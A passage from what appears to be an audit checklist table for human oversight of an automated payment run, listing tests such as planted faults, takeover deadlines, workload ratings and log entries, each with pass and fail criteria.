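| Count refusals of harmless requests | Far rarer than refusals of planted faults | About as common |
| Compare planted faults early and late in the shift | No meaningful fall, with enough tests to detect one | A clear fall, or too few tests to tell |
| Simulate a duplicate payment during the run | The clerk stops the run before the bank receives the payment | The clerk notices too late or not at all |
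| Trigger takeover requests without warning | At least 95% of responses, including finding the fault, finish before the deadline | More than 5% finish late |
| Ask for workload ratings at fixed times and just after busy periods | Ratings stay below the agreed limit, and the clerk still catches faults | Ratings exceed the limit, or are low while the clerk misses faults |
| Inspect the log | It separates a person's approval from an expired timer | Both appear as "approved" |
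| Ask what happens to a clerk who refuses often | The clerk has authority to refuse and loses nothing by it | Refusing hurts the clerk's targets or pay |
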